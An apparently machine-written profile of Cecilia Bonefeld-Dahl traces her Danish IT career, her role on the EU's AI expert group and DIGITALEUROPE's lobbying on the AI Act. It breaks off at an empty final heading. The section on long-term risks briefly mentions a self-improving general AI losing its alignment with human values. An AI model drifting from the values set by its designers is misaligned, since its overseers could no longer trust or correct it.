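# Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl: from the Danish IT industry to Director-General of DIGITALEUROPE

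## Career in Danish IT and appointment to DIGITALEUROPE, up to 2017

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is a Danish technology executive and the Director-General of DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels trade association for the digital industry. She took the post in 2017 after more than twenty years in information technology, during which she worked at IBM and Oracle, ran the company GlobeIT and chaired the Danish ICT industry association (IT-Branchen, or ITB). She still spoke for DIGITALEUROPE in October 2026, when she argued in a Tech.eu interview, *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026), that Europe's technology ambitions depend on what happens beyond policymaking, such as in investment and public procurement.

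Her career matters to AI policy mainly because she led DIGITALEUROPE while the European Union wrote the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and then amended it in 2026. The industry body argued over the text throughout that time. She also sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI before it drafted the law. It is harder to say how much difference she made. Nearly everything on record about her earlier career comes from organisations that employed her or invited her to speak, and they had little reason to check it closely.

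### Trade associations and EU law

Companies in the same industry pay a trade association to speak for them as a group. Its staff follow new legislation, ask members for their views, draft a position that most of them can accept and present it to officials and politicians. Associations usually provide more everyday services too. IT-Branchen (ITB) offers companies a business network, events and consulting alongside political representation, according to its *Membership benefits*.

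DIGITALEUROPE's members are large companies and national technology associations. These associations include DI Digital, the technology branch of the Confederation of Danish Industry, whose new director gave an interview for DIGITALEUROPE's *Denmark was rather brave in its early adoption of digital technologies* (2021). Having associations as members probably explains the very large numbers in DIGITALEUROPE's publicity. A small Danish software firm that pays dues only to a national association can still be counted among the more than 56,000 companies that DIGITALEUROPE represents. Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Cecilie Bonefeld-Dahl*, a 2026 speaker's biography with her first name misspelled in the heading, gives this figure.

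The head of a trade association has a harder job than a company's own lobbyist. One firm generally knows what it wants, but an association must first settle differences among members who may compete with one another. The agreed position is often vaguer than any member would have written alone, but the association can tell a minister that a whole industry supports it. Large companies can also lobby without an association, and a few chief executives can agree on what to ask for more easily than a federation can. In June 2026 the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a standing lobby group with a direct line to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* that they wanted the EU to cut rules faster, rethink its approach to mergers and build European champions.

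The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. They usually agree on that text in closed negotiations with the Commission, called trilogues.

A lobbyist therefore has several chances to change a law, starting before it is proposed. The Commission often holds a public consultation at that stage, and answering consultations is a large part of an association's routine work. On 15 December 2016, eleven weeks before it announced Bonefeld-Dahl's appointment, DIGITALEUROPE answered one on Horizon 2020, then the EU's research funding programme. Its response, *Evaluating Horizon 2020 and Thinking Ahead* (2016), explained that its members joined the programme to work with researchers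 across Europe, build momentum for global standards and get early access to future markets. The first page carries the association's number in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that try to influence its institutions. National associations become most useful later, when the Council takes up a proposal, because they already know their own country's ministers and civil servants.

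In 2019, an interviewer for the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) asked Bonefeld-Dahl how she meant to reconcile public and economic interests. "I do not see our work differing from the public good," she answered in FWF's *We need to be more ambitious*. She reasoned that DIGITALEUROPE's members make technologies that reduce energy consumption and improve education and healthcare. That may well be true of many of their products, but her answer does not address cases where a rule would cost the members money and protect somebody else, many of which later arose with the AI Act.

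### IBM, Oracle and GlobeIT

Bonefeld-Dahl worked in business before she became a lobbyist. When DIGITALEUROPE (2017) announced her appointment, it credited her with more than 20 years in the information and communication technology industry. She had held "international positions" at IBM and Oracle, and had worked with small and medium-sized enterprises, "building business across Europe and China".

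None of her published biographies includes a job title, year or country for her work at IBM and Oracle. The descriptions have also changed slightly over time. By 2026 the Copenhagen Democracy Summit was introducing her as someone who had held "senior international roles" at the two companies and had worked with SMEs across Europe and Asia. The first version did not include the word "senior", and China was the only part of Asia it mentioned. Both versions may be accurate, but without job titles there is no way to judge how senior she was.

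Bonefeld-Dahl founded GlobeIT as a "global SAP implementation company and cloud provider", according to *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl*, a biography on the European Commission's website. SAP is a German software maker whose main product lets a company run its accounts, orders, stock and payroll from one shared set of data. Customers can rarely use such a system straight away, so an implementation firm sets it up to match the way they work, moves their old records across and trains their staff. In a large company this can take years. A cloud provider rents out computing power or software over the internet, so customers do not have to buy and maintain their own servers.

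Accounts of her role at GlobeIT differ. In 2017, DIGITALEUROPE called her the current CEO of "GLOBIT" and did not say who founded it. Later biographies use the spelling "GlobeIT" and call her the founder, but not CEO. She could easily have been both. Descriptions of the business also changed. The European Internet Forum, which is led by members of the European Parliament, called GlobeIT simply a "cloud provider" in a biography from her time on the expert group on AI, and only later texts mention the SAP work.

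Aspen Digital's *Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl* matches the Commission's page almost word for word on her business career, which suggests that both hosts published a text from her own office, so these biographies should not be counted as separate sources. None of them gives the year she founded the company, the number of people it employed, its customers or what became of it after she moved to Brussels. "Global" could describe a firm with offices on three continents or a small consultancy with a few clients abroad.

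### The Danish ICT industry association

Bonefeld-Dahl sat on ITB's executive board for five years, so from about 2008, and became chair in 2013. In March 2017 she was both chair of ITB and CEO of GlobeIT. Jørgen Bardenfleth, an earlier chair, had also combined the post with a job in business. He was a director at Microsoft Denmark when ITB's board chose him, according to Øresund Org's *Bardenfleth new chairman of the ITB*, and had already spent 14 years on the association's board and executive committee. On taking over, he said that small and medium-sized firms were the key to the future of Danish IT.

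The fullest account of Bonefeld-Dahl's views from this period is *ITB wants Denmark in the global IT driving seat*, a ConsultantNews interview about the prospects for 2015. ITB then had around 300 members, from global companies to local start-ups, and ConsultantNews called it Denmark's largest independent trade association for IT and telecom companies.

Her main request to politicians concerned tax. She suggested that the state let small new companies defer tax for some years if they spent their profits on jobs and development. She argued that Danish technology firms needed capital to expand abroad, and that high payroll costs used up profits they might otherwise have reinvested. If nothing changed, she expected foreign buyers to take over the promising firms, or the firms to move their development work abroad, and Denmark to lose the income either way.

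She also thought Denmark should train people who understood both business and technology, because much of the technical work that Danish consultants used to do on their customers' premises had gone to India or disappeared. She cited Uber and the Danish taxi app Drivr as examples, and said that if Danes did not invent new business models, others would do so elsewhere. A 2016 survey by ITB supported the complaint about skills. It found that 42 percent of Danish companies had trouble filling IT specialist posts, and that a third of IT companies had given up on recruiting for such jobs in 2015. The association had an interest in showing a shortage, though Aarhus University, which had IT graduates to place, also cited the figures when publicising a careers fair.

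Bonefeld-Dahl said cloud services had been a great help to smaller companies because they needed little starting capital and worked quickly. ConsultantNews introduced her only as ITB's chair and did not mention GlobeIT. She was probably already running that company, though her start there is undated, and if so she was recommending the kind of product she sold. Association chairs who come from the industry are often in that position, and the advice was not unusual for 2015.

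Asked which projects would occupy consultants in 2015, she talked about IT security and privacy and complained that nobody had worked out how police should operate online. She said people had "legislated our way out of problems" in the physical world over many years, but the online world was still too new for that. She called for "new, agile, adjustable legislation". She therefore wanted more regulation of technology then, at least where security was concerned. She did not explain how a law could be adjustable and still give companies rules to plan by, a problem that came up again in the debates over the AI Act.

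ITB also did practical work besides lobbying. On 12 January 2017 it published the first Danish standard contract for IT operations with DANSK IT and an association of IT lawyers. Representatives of the three bodies had drafted it with the law professor Henrik Udsen. According to DANSK IT's *Første standardaftale for it-drift til mindre og mellemstore virksomheder er klar* (2017), the contract gave customers and suppliers a shared starting point, so that smaller companies could reach an agreement with less effort and less risk of a dispute. It is unclear whether Bonefeld-Dahl worked on the contract herself, but it appeared while she was chair and suited the smaller firms she spoke for.

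DIGITALEUROPE made two claims about her record as chair. The first was that ITB's membership had risen by 50 percent under her leadership, and that a merger with another ICT association in early 2017 had brought in 60 more members. DIGITALEUROPE did not name the other association or give totals, but the figure of about 300 members from the ConsultantNews interview allows a rough estimate. If membership grew steadily from 2013 and the figure dates from that period of growth, ITB began with between 200 and 300 members and had between 300 and 450 before the merger. The 60 new members would then have added another 13 to 20 percent.

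It is unclear how much of ITB's growth was due to her. The Danish IT sector was short of staff and expanding, which makes recruiting members easier, and ITB kept growing after she left. A later head of the association, Natasha Friis Saxberg, represents more than 800 companies with 117,000 employees, according to Amrop's *A Broader Vision of Diversity*.

DIGITALEUROPE also wrote that she had built a strong collaboration with the Danish government, and that the government had "directly drawn on" ITB's positions on ICT security, disruptive business models, telecoms and education. It named no law, strategy or ministry. The claim is plausible, because governments do borrow from trade associations, which often know the technical detail better than civil servants do. But it came from her new employer on the day it introduced her. Her later biographies from Aspen Digital and the European Internet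 Forum are safer to rely on. Both credit her with leading the development of ITB's positions on those subjects and on business digitalisation, but do not mention the government using them.

### Export posts and the move to Brussels

Bonefeld-Dahl held other Danish posts besides the one at ITB. She was on the board of the Danish Chamber of Commerce when DIGITALEUROPE appointed her. According to her biography on geopolitique.eu, she also served on the executive board of the Royal Danish Export Council and chaired the Export Grant Committee under the Danish Foreign Ministry. The European Internet Forum has "Export Ministry" instead of Export Council, almost certainly by mistake, since the Foreign Ministry is responsible for export promotion in Denmark. Neither source gives dates for the two export posts, and DIGITALEUROPE's announcement omitted them. The posts fit her advice to Danish IT consultants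 in the ConsultantNews interview to "look outwards" instead of focusing on Denmark.

By 2017 she had also sat on DIGITALEUROPE's executive board and on its Digital Advisory Council, a group of industry leaders who met senior EU politicians to give them a broad view of the sector. DIGITALEUROPE said the council provided feedback that can get lost in technical discussions of particular legislative proposals. Federations of this kind generally fill their boards from their members, so she most likely held her board seat through ITB, though the association did not say so.

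DIGITALEUROPE announced her appointment as Director-General, succeeding John Higgins, on 1 March 2017. Markus Borchert, the association's president, said that "Europe needs to attract and sustain the world's best technology companies" and that she would have an important role in the sector's contribution to Europe's digital transformation. The case for her rested on her inside knowledge of DIGITALEUROPE, her two decades in the industry and her results at ITB, which made her a sensible choice. She had also worked for very large companies and run her own, which was relevant because DIGITALEUROPE has to satisfy both global corporations and national associations with many small firms as members.

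Press coverage added little to the announcement. *DigitalEurope Appoints New Director General*, in the display industry trade publication Display Daily, repeated the membership figures and the misspelled company name from the announcement and included no reporting of its own. Neither the announcement nor the article mentioned artificial intelligence. Her policy subjects until then had been security, telecoms, education and new business models. The Commission set up its expert group on AI and gave her a seat fifteen months later, in June 2018.

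## The Commission's expert group on AI, 2018 to 2020

In March 2018 the European Commission invited applications to a new High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which would propose ethics guidelines and recommend policies on AI. According to the Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, the group's advice could inform new laws but would not bind the Commission, and members would receive only their expenses.

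Individuals who joined in a personal capacity faced stricter terms than organisations did, as they had to act in the public interest and disclose possible conflicts of interest. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups could apply as organisations and send a representative. DIGITALEUROPE called itself "a key member of the Group" in *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020), which suggests that the association held the seat and Bonefeld-Dahl represented it. If so, her role was to speak for the industry.

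### Members

The Commission had planned for up to 30 members. On 14 June 2018 it appointed 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

Counts of the membership differ. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, published in English by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch in 2019, lists 23 company representatives among the 52 members, or 26 including lobby associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, provided the official figures in reply to a question from the European Parliament. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) puts the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and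 four from public bodies.

Breton explained that the Commission had replaced departing members from a reserve list. EUobserver's count of 56 members may therefore include everyone who served at any point. Industry made up between 46 and 50 percent of the members in all three counts.

Some companies also had more than one way to take part in the discussion. Markus Noga, an SAP employee, was a member of the group, and its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. The DIGITALEUROPE membership list in a position paper the association published that November (DIGITALEUROPE, 2019) includes SAP, as well as Airbus, Google and Nokia, which also had their own people on the group.

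Thiébault Weber, who represented European trade unions, told EUobserver that six civil society members were far too few. He said it was "not a democratic process at all" and complained that members did not know the selection criteria. Breton answered that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl praised "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group with members from all types of backgrounds".

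She was right that the members' backgrounds varied. They came from 28 countries and 44 percent were women, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission. But Weber was complaining about how many seats each interest held, and a group with varied nationalities and professions can still draw half its members from business. EUobserver also reported that at least nine of the academics and civil society members worked with institutions that had funding ties to large technology companies. Two of them, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, denied that the money affected their advice.

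### The guidelines and the assessment list

The group had about six months to draft its voluntary ethics guidelines and three more to revise them. It published a draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and released the final version on 8 April 2019.

The guidelines move from general principles to practical checks. They begin with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and why it reached a decision. From these the group derived seven requirements for AI systems:

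- people can make their own informed decisions and oversee the system
- the system is safe, accurate and hard to attack
- personal data stay private, and the data used are of good quality
- decisions can be traced and explained
- the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone
- society and the environment benefit, or at least do not suffer
- someone answers for the results, and auditors can check them

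The last chapter turns the requirements into an assessment list of questions that an organisation can work through when it builds or uses a system.

As co-rapporteur for this list, Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting it and finding agreement on it. The work suited a trade association because its members would have to answer the questions. She said that companies and governments needed "concrete and pragmatic guidance".

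The group had wanted to try the list on a few real systems before publishing it, but ran out of time. Smuha wrote that the group instead proposed a pilot phase, which gave it some extra months. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, organisations could test the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and report back through a survey, an online forum or, in some cases, in-depth interviews.

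Bonefeld-Dahl was enthusiastic about the pilot and called it "agile policy sandboxing". In a regulatory sandbox, companies usually test a new product under a regulator's supervision, but here the organisations were testing the draft rules. The idea gave some substance to the "agile, adjustable legislation" she had called for before she came to Brussels. Officials could try a rule on the people who would have to follow it and correct it before it became final. That is easy with a voluntary checklist, but a long trial of a binding law also delays whatever protection the law offers. She did not discuss this drawback in her statement.

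### The dispute over red lines

The guidelines' most contested passage concerned uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define these red lines. They held several workshops, and according to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

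Metzinger told EUobserver that after several meetings the chair, Ala-Pietilä, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had threatened to leave the group unless the word stayed out of the text.

Neither article dates these events, but the group had softened its language by the time it published the draft. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists the four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and notes that members had not agreed how far each one raised concerns. Metzinger had therefore already lost the argument about prohibitions when the public consultation on these concerns began.

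The draft also qualified its objections to most of the four. It objected to citizen scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights", which leaves room for scoring that people consent to and respects their rights. It accepted that identifying people can be desirable, for example to detect fraud. On autonomous weapons, the group backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. The group came close to a flat rule only on covert systems, writing that a person must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

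Klöver and Fanta reported that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the final version. "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," Metzinger told them. That is a slight overstatement. Smuha quotes a passage in the final guidelines under which certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". The group kept the idea of an absolute limit but no longer named the uses that crossed it. A named prohibition would have mattered much more to a company deciding whether to sell a facial recognition system.

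The group's rules help explain why a threat to leave could work. The group adopted documents by consensus, and if that failed, a simple majority, 27 of the 52 members, could decide. If the 26 industry representatives voted together, the others could not outvote them. Smuha argued that consensus prevented any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the rest. That is true of adding text, but consensus also makes it easier for a determined minority to keep text out.

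Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that industry members, Bonefeld-Dahl first and foremost, had been keen to play down the risks of AI, and that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta in 2019 and did not respond to EUobserver in 2022.

The general account is credible, because Metzinger and Pachl both took part, spoke under their own names and described a change that is visible in the published text. Pachl's claim about Bonefeld-Dahl is weaker, because Pachl is the only witness, represented an opposing interest and was about to negotiate the group's next report with Bonefeld-Dahl. Metzinger blamed the chair and industry representatives in general. Neither article cites minutes of the discussions, although the Commission had promised to publish the group's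 minutes in its Register of Expert Groups.

Bonefeld-Dahl's silence is weak evidence either way, since members had a duty of professional secrecy, though others evidently talked despite it. She probably opposed the term, given whom she represented. Pachl's claim that she led the opposition is much less certain. Industry was not wholly united, since Bergmann had helped to write the list while working for Zalando.

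### Long-term risks

The group also cut a section on long-term risks. It covered artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence (a system able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) that improves itself without supervision. Metzinger and other members argued that such developments were very unlikely but that the possible harm was great enough to justify research. According to a footnote in the AI HLEG draft, a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

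Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, reportedly threatened to withdraw over this section. The final guidelines reduced the section to a footnote stating that some members regarded these scenarios as examples of long-term risks, while many others considered them unrealistic.

Smuha wrote that no other point caused as much discussion, and that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. She added that on the most controversial points, such as AGI, the divisions often did not follow stakeholder groups. This fits the dispute well but is less useful as a reply to Metzinger on red lines, which she did not give as an example. None of these accounts connects Bonefeld-Dahl with the removal of the long-term section.

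### Recommendations on regulation

Bonefeld-Dahl's second task, for which she and Pachl were jointly responsible, was to draft the group's proposals on governance and regulation, part of its Policy and Investment Recommendations. Klöver and Fanta reported that early talks had become heated, and DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. The group had suspended the discussion in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the ethics guidelines.

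The expert group published its recommendations on 26 June 2019. The European Commission counts 33 of them, while *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group, refers to more than 100. The larger number presumably includes the numbered sub-points under each recommendation.

The chapter on regulation went further than the dispute over red lines might have suggested. According to Smuha, the group asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in the guidelines. It also wanted the Commission to consider three legal duties for systems that could significantly affect people's lives: keeping records that make decisions traceable, allowing audits, and submitting to oversight before deployment. Elsewhere in the report, the group called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. This revived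 at least one of Metzinger's red lines within three months, and the AI Act later included several prohibitions.

In her statement that day, Bonefeld-Dahl praised the overall approach but said DIGITALEUROPE "would disagree with some of the recommendations", which she did not identify (DIGITALEUROPE, 2019). She highlighted the passages on regulatory sandboxes, access to data, skills, and rules that are proportionate to risk and build on existing law. She did not highlight the possible new duties or the scoring ban, so they are the most likely points of disagreement, but this is a guess.

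People on the other side were not satisfied either. Pachl later told EUobserver that the advice on regulation had "ended up being a rather watered-down part of the overall report". The digital rights organisation Access Now also had a seat on the group. Its *More big words on AI, but where are the actions* acknowledged some progress but said the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, argued in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020) that the group had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy.

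Bonefeld-Dahl explained some of the reasons for her position in an interview with FWF in 2019, shortly before speaking at a conference session on 23 August. She said the term "artificial intelligence" was often misleading, because all the technologies so far were "only tools to help enable humans in our tasks". "AI is not a new thing," she added, pointing out that aircraft had used it for take-off and landing for decades. She complained of "unfounded fears" and of policies based on populist views.

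In its November 2019 paper, DIGITALEUROPE took the position that if AI is an old kind of tool, existing law on products, data and discrimination probably covers much of it, and lawmakers should look for gaps before writing new law. It wanted any rules to depend on the particular use and its risks, opposed a "full legislative overhaul" and thought the EU's laws on product liability and machinery still worked well. It also asked the Commission to extend the pilot phase and give the expert group a key role in future policy.

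The argument has some merit, since many harms from AI, such as discrimination in hiring, were already illegal. But her aircraft example is awkward for the case against new rules, because aviation authorities require manufacturers to prove that such systems are safe before airlines may use them. The expert group had just suggested considering something similar for AI that significantly affects people's lives.

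### "Ethics washing" and the end of the mandate

Metzinger's larger criticism was that the exercise risked becoming "ethics washing", by which he meant companies taking part in ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. He said that politicians sometimes did much the same. In extracts from his commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

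Smuha replied that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so it made little sense to blame the group for writing them. She added that the same experts also had to advise on binding rules, that many EU laws already applied to AI, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new laws. She had helped to run the process she was defending, but these points are easy to check. Every member, including Metzinger, signed the guidelines, though each could have filed a dissenting opinion.

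The guidelines did not prevent a law. By August 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. It is less clear whether the ethics work caused a delay. The group suspended its talks on regulation in November 2018, and Klöver and Fanta thought this served DIGITALEUROPE well. But the group still delivered the recommendations in June 2019, about a month after the date in the December draft. The suspension probably shortened the debate over regulation more than it delayed the law.

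The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year. On 17 July 2020 the group published the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist with a web version. DIGITALEUROPE said it had been "instrumental" in developing the list, a fair claim given Bonefeld-Dahl's role as co-rapporteur, though it did not specify what she had contributed. Lawmakers later cited the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles in the preamble to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (*Recital 27*).

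The group's last report, on healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector, followed on 23 July. "It hasn't always been simple or straightforward," Bonefeld-Dahl said of the work. In its announcement, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) wrote that the group had found Europeans well protected from potential harm or discrimination, and that the main obstacles to AI in those sectors were shortages of skills, shared data and digital infrastructure. The group had asked the Commission a year earlier to explore binding rules.

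## The writing of the AI Act and her wider advisory posts, 2020 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and set stricter duties for riskier uses. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary, and eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, there were four levels:

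- prohibited uses, such as social scoring by governments and systems that manipulate people against their free will
- high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or evaluates evidence for the police, which had to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security
- systems such as chatbots, which had only transparency duties
- everything else, such as spam filters, which the draft left alone

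The last group contained the vast majority of AI systems. For high-risk systems, the Commission borrowed a procedure called conformity assessment from EU product law. Companies that make machinery or medical devices must use it to show that a product meets the legal requirements before they sell it. Makers of high-risk AI would have to do the same.

### DIGITALEUROPE's position in 2020 and 2021

Ten months earlier, in June 2020, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) had responded to the White Paper in which the Commission first set out these ideas. The association kept to its 2019 view that rules should depend on the particular use and its risks. It wanted officials to judge those risks by considering how likely a harm was as well as how severe, and what society would lose if nobody used the system.

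The association was much less keen on compulsory assessments before sale. It preferred companies to govern themselves, perhaps with a voluntary certificate for the way they develop AI. A company could then release new versions without being reassessed each time. However, a well-run company can still produce a faulty system, and a certificate for its procedures would not reveal the fault.

DIGITALEUROPE still saw "little to no gaps" in the rules on safety and liability. It also wanted to remove "immaterial damages", such as emotional distress, from the definition of risk, which it considered too vague a concept for companies to plan around. But the Commission put exam scoring on its high-risk list, and if software wrongly marks down a student's exam, most of the harm is immaterial.

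The Commission's draft therefore matched DIGITALEUROPE's position on uses and low-risk systems but not on assessments. The match is poor evidence that the association influenced the draft, since the White Paper had taken a risk-based approach before the association responded.

Bonefeld-Dahl (2021) explained what she would look for in the Commission's draft the day before it was published, in *Seven questions to ask when looking at the EU's new AI regulation*. Her most specific concern was software. She argued that conformity assessment had been developed for physical products, and that a company that needs to fix a security flaw cannot wait weeks for approval. She added that most software companies working on AI were small and had never been through the procedure. Her point about small companies was stronger than the one about delays, because the draft required a new assessment only after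 a substantial modification, and a routine security fix would rarely count as one.

She called the proposal "a good baseline" when it appeared, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021). She asked for money and guidance for small companies, and for industry to sit on the new European AI Board "on an equal footing with public stakeholders". Lawmakers eventually gave the board's seats to the member states and put industry in a separate advisory forum.

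### Regulating models as well as uses

The draft worked best for systems with a clear purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, because one company may use it to write advertisements and another to screen job applicants. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* noted that the draft effectively exempted the developers of such general-purpose models from several requirements.

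If the law regulates only uses, the company that turns a model into a hiring tool has to make the tool safe. If the law also regulates models, the original developer has duties too, whatever customers later do with the model. DIGITALEUROPE objected that regulating models abandoned the link between duties and risk. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and its developer cannot foresee every use.

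The main argument for regulating models is that some problems begin in the model and the companies that build on it cannot fix them. In April 2023, AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* presented a policy brief with more than 50 signatories and stated that the risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". The maker of a hiring tool can test a model's answers and block some bad ones, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model to remove a bias. The same bias may affect every other product built on that model.

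Developers do not fully understand their models either. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. This is a reason to test models before release, though it also means a developer may miss a dangerous ability.

Lawmakers gradually accepted duties on general-purpose AI. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces the change to the Council, whose French presidency added some duties for general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to them. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and adopted duties for all "foundation models" (the usual term at the time), regardless of risk category.

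That spring, DIGITALEUROPE gathered its own evidence for *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) through interviews with nine start-ups and smaller companies about the draft law. The paper reported that participants appeared "genuinely committed and positive to the need for AI regulation", a frank finding for a lobby group to publish. But DIGITALEUROPE had chosen all nine from nominees for its own start-up award, so their answers cannot represent small companies in general.

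In October, DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked for a 48-month transition period so that technical standards would be ready in time. Lawmakers settled on two to three years for high-risk systems and extended the deadlines in 2026.

### The joint letter of November 2023

Negotiations stalled in mid-November 2023. The German broadcaster DW reported that Germany, France and Italy opposed strict rules for foundation models because they feared harming European developers such as Aleph Alpha. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* described a code of conduct under which developers would publish information about their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies.

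On 23 November, Bonefeld-Dahl and the heads of 32 national associations published DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), which supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency. Her former association, ITB, also signed. "Let's not regulate them out of existence before they get a chance to scale," the signatories wrote. They wanted developers and customers to share information and divide responsibilities between themselves, and lawmakers to remove overlaps with existing laws such as the one on medical devices. They also thought existing copyright law could deal with disputes over AI.

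The signatories warned that a company with 50 employees could pay "well over €300,000" to put one AI product on the market. They took the figure from a study for the Commission's impact assessment of the 2021 proposal, which came before the dispute over foundation models, so it could not have measured the cost of the disputed rules. The signatories also did not mention that the expensive duties applied only to high-risk systems.

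Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre, tried to estimate what rules for foundation models would cost developers. It proposed two tiers, with disclosure duties for all commercial models and stricter duties for those with the greatest impact. Of the 16 items in its basic transparency report, it expected 13 to cost developers very little and three to have "some cost". These informal estimates left out lawyers' pay, and the centre could not confidently estimate the cost of the stricter tier. It asked developers who complained about costs to say which items were especially expensive, something the joint letter had not done.

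Some small companies also disagreed with DIGITALEUROPE. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance supported light rules for start-ups but wanted independent assessments of the largest models. Otherwise, it argued, dominant developers would pass compliance work on to the smaller companies that used their models. This was a serious problem for DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to divide responsibilities by agreement, because small customers have little power to negotiate with large AI developers.

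The letter's most technical claim was that the concept of "high-impact" foundation models "cannot be measured and is not future proof". The DIGITAL SME Alliance thought it could be measured, and suggested thresholds for computing power, end users and business users.

### The political deal and the final law

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that included two tiers of rules for foundation models. Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that developers of these models would have to provide technical documentation and detailed summaries of their training content. Models with systemic risk would also have to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and follow rules on cybersecurity and energy efficiency. Fully open-source models would get lighter treatment.

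In DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), Bonefeld-Dahl said, "We have a deal, but at what cost?" She complained that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had turned the risk-based approach "on its head", and that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. She was particularly worried about small software companies with no experience of product law, a concern she had raised in 2021.

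It was unfair to call the rules for general-purpose AI "last-minute". The Council had started to add such duties in 2022, and the Parliament had adopted its own version six months before the deal, although negotiators did settle the two-tier design late. The new rules also kept the original structure of prohibited and high-risk uses. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, Bonefeld-Dahl's old opponent on the expert group, made the opposite complaint, that the law did too little about manipulation and discrimination.

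DIGITALEUROPE had already accepted transparency rules, so its main defeat was the upper tier of rules, for models that pose systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would reach that number in less than 12 days.

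Lawmakers did find something to measure, as the threshold shows, but the letter was partly right. Computing power indicates how much work went into a model, not what the model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes it as only one approximation of a model's capabilities and says the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with other tests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that their model poses none, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explained.

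The letter's doubts about the future were also reasonable. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, but the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. Unless the Commission raises it, models that are no longer near the frontier will exceed it as developers use more computing power.

### Seats on advisory bodies

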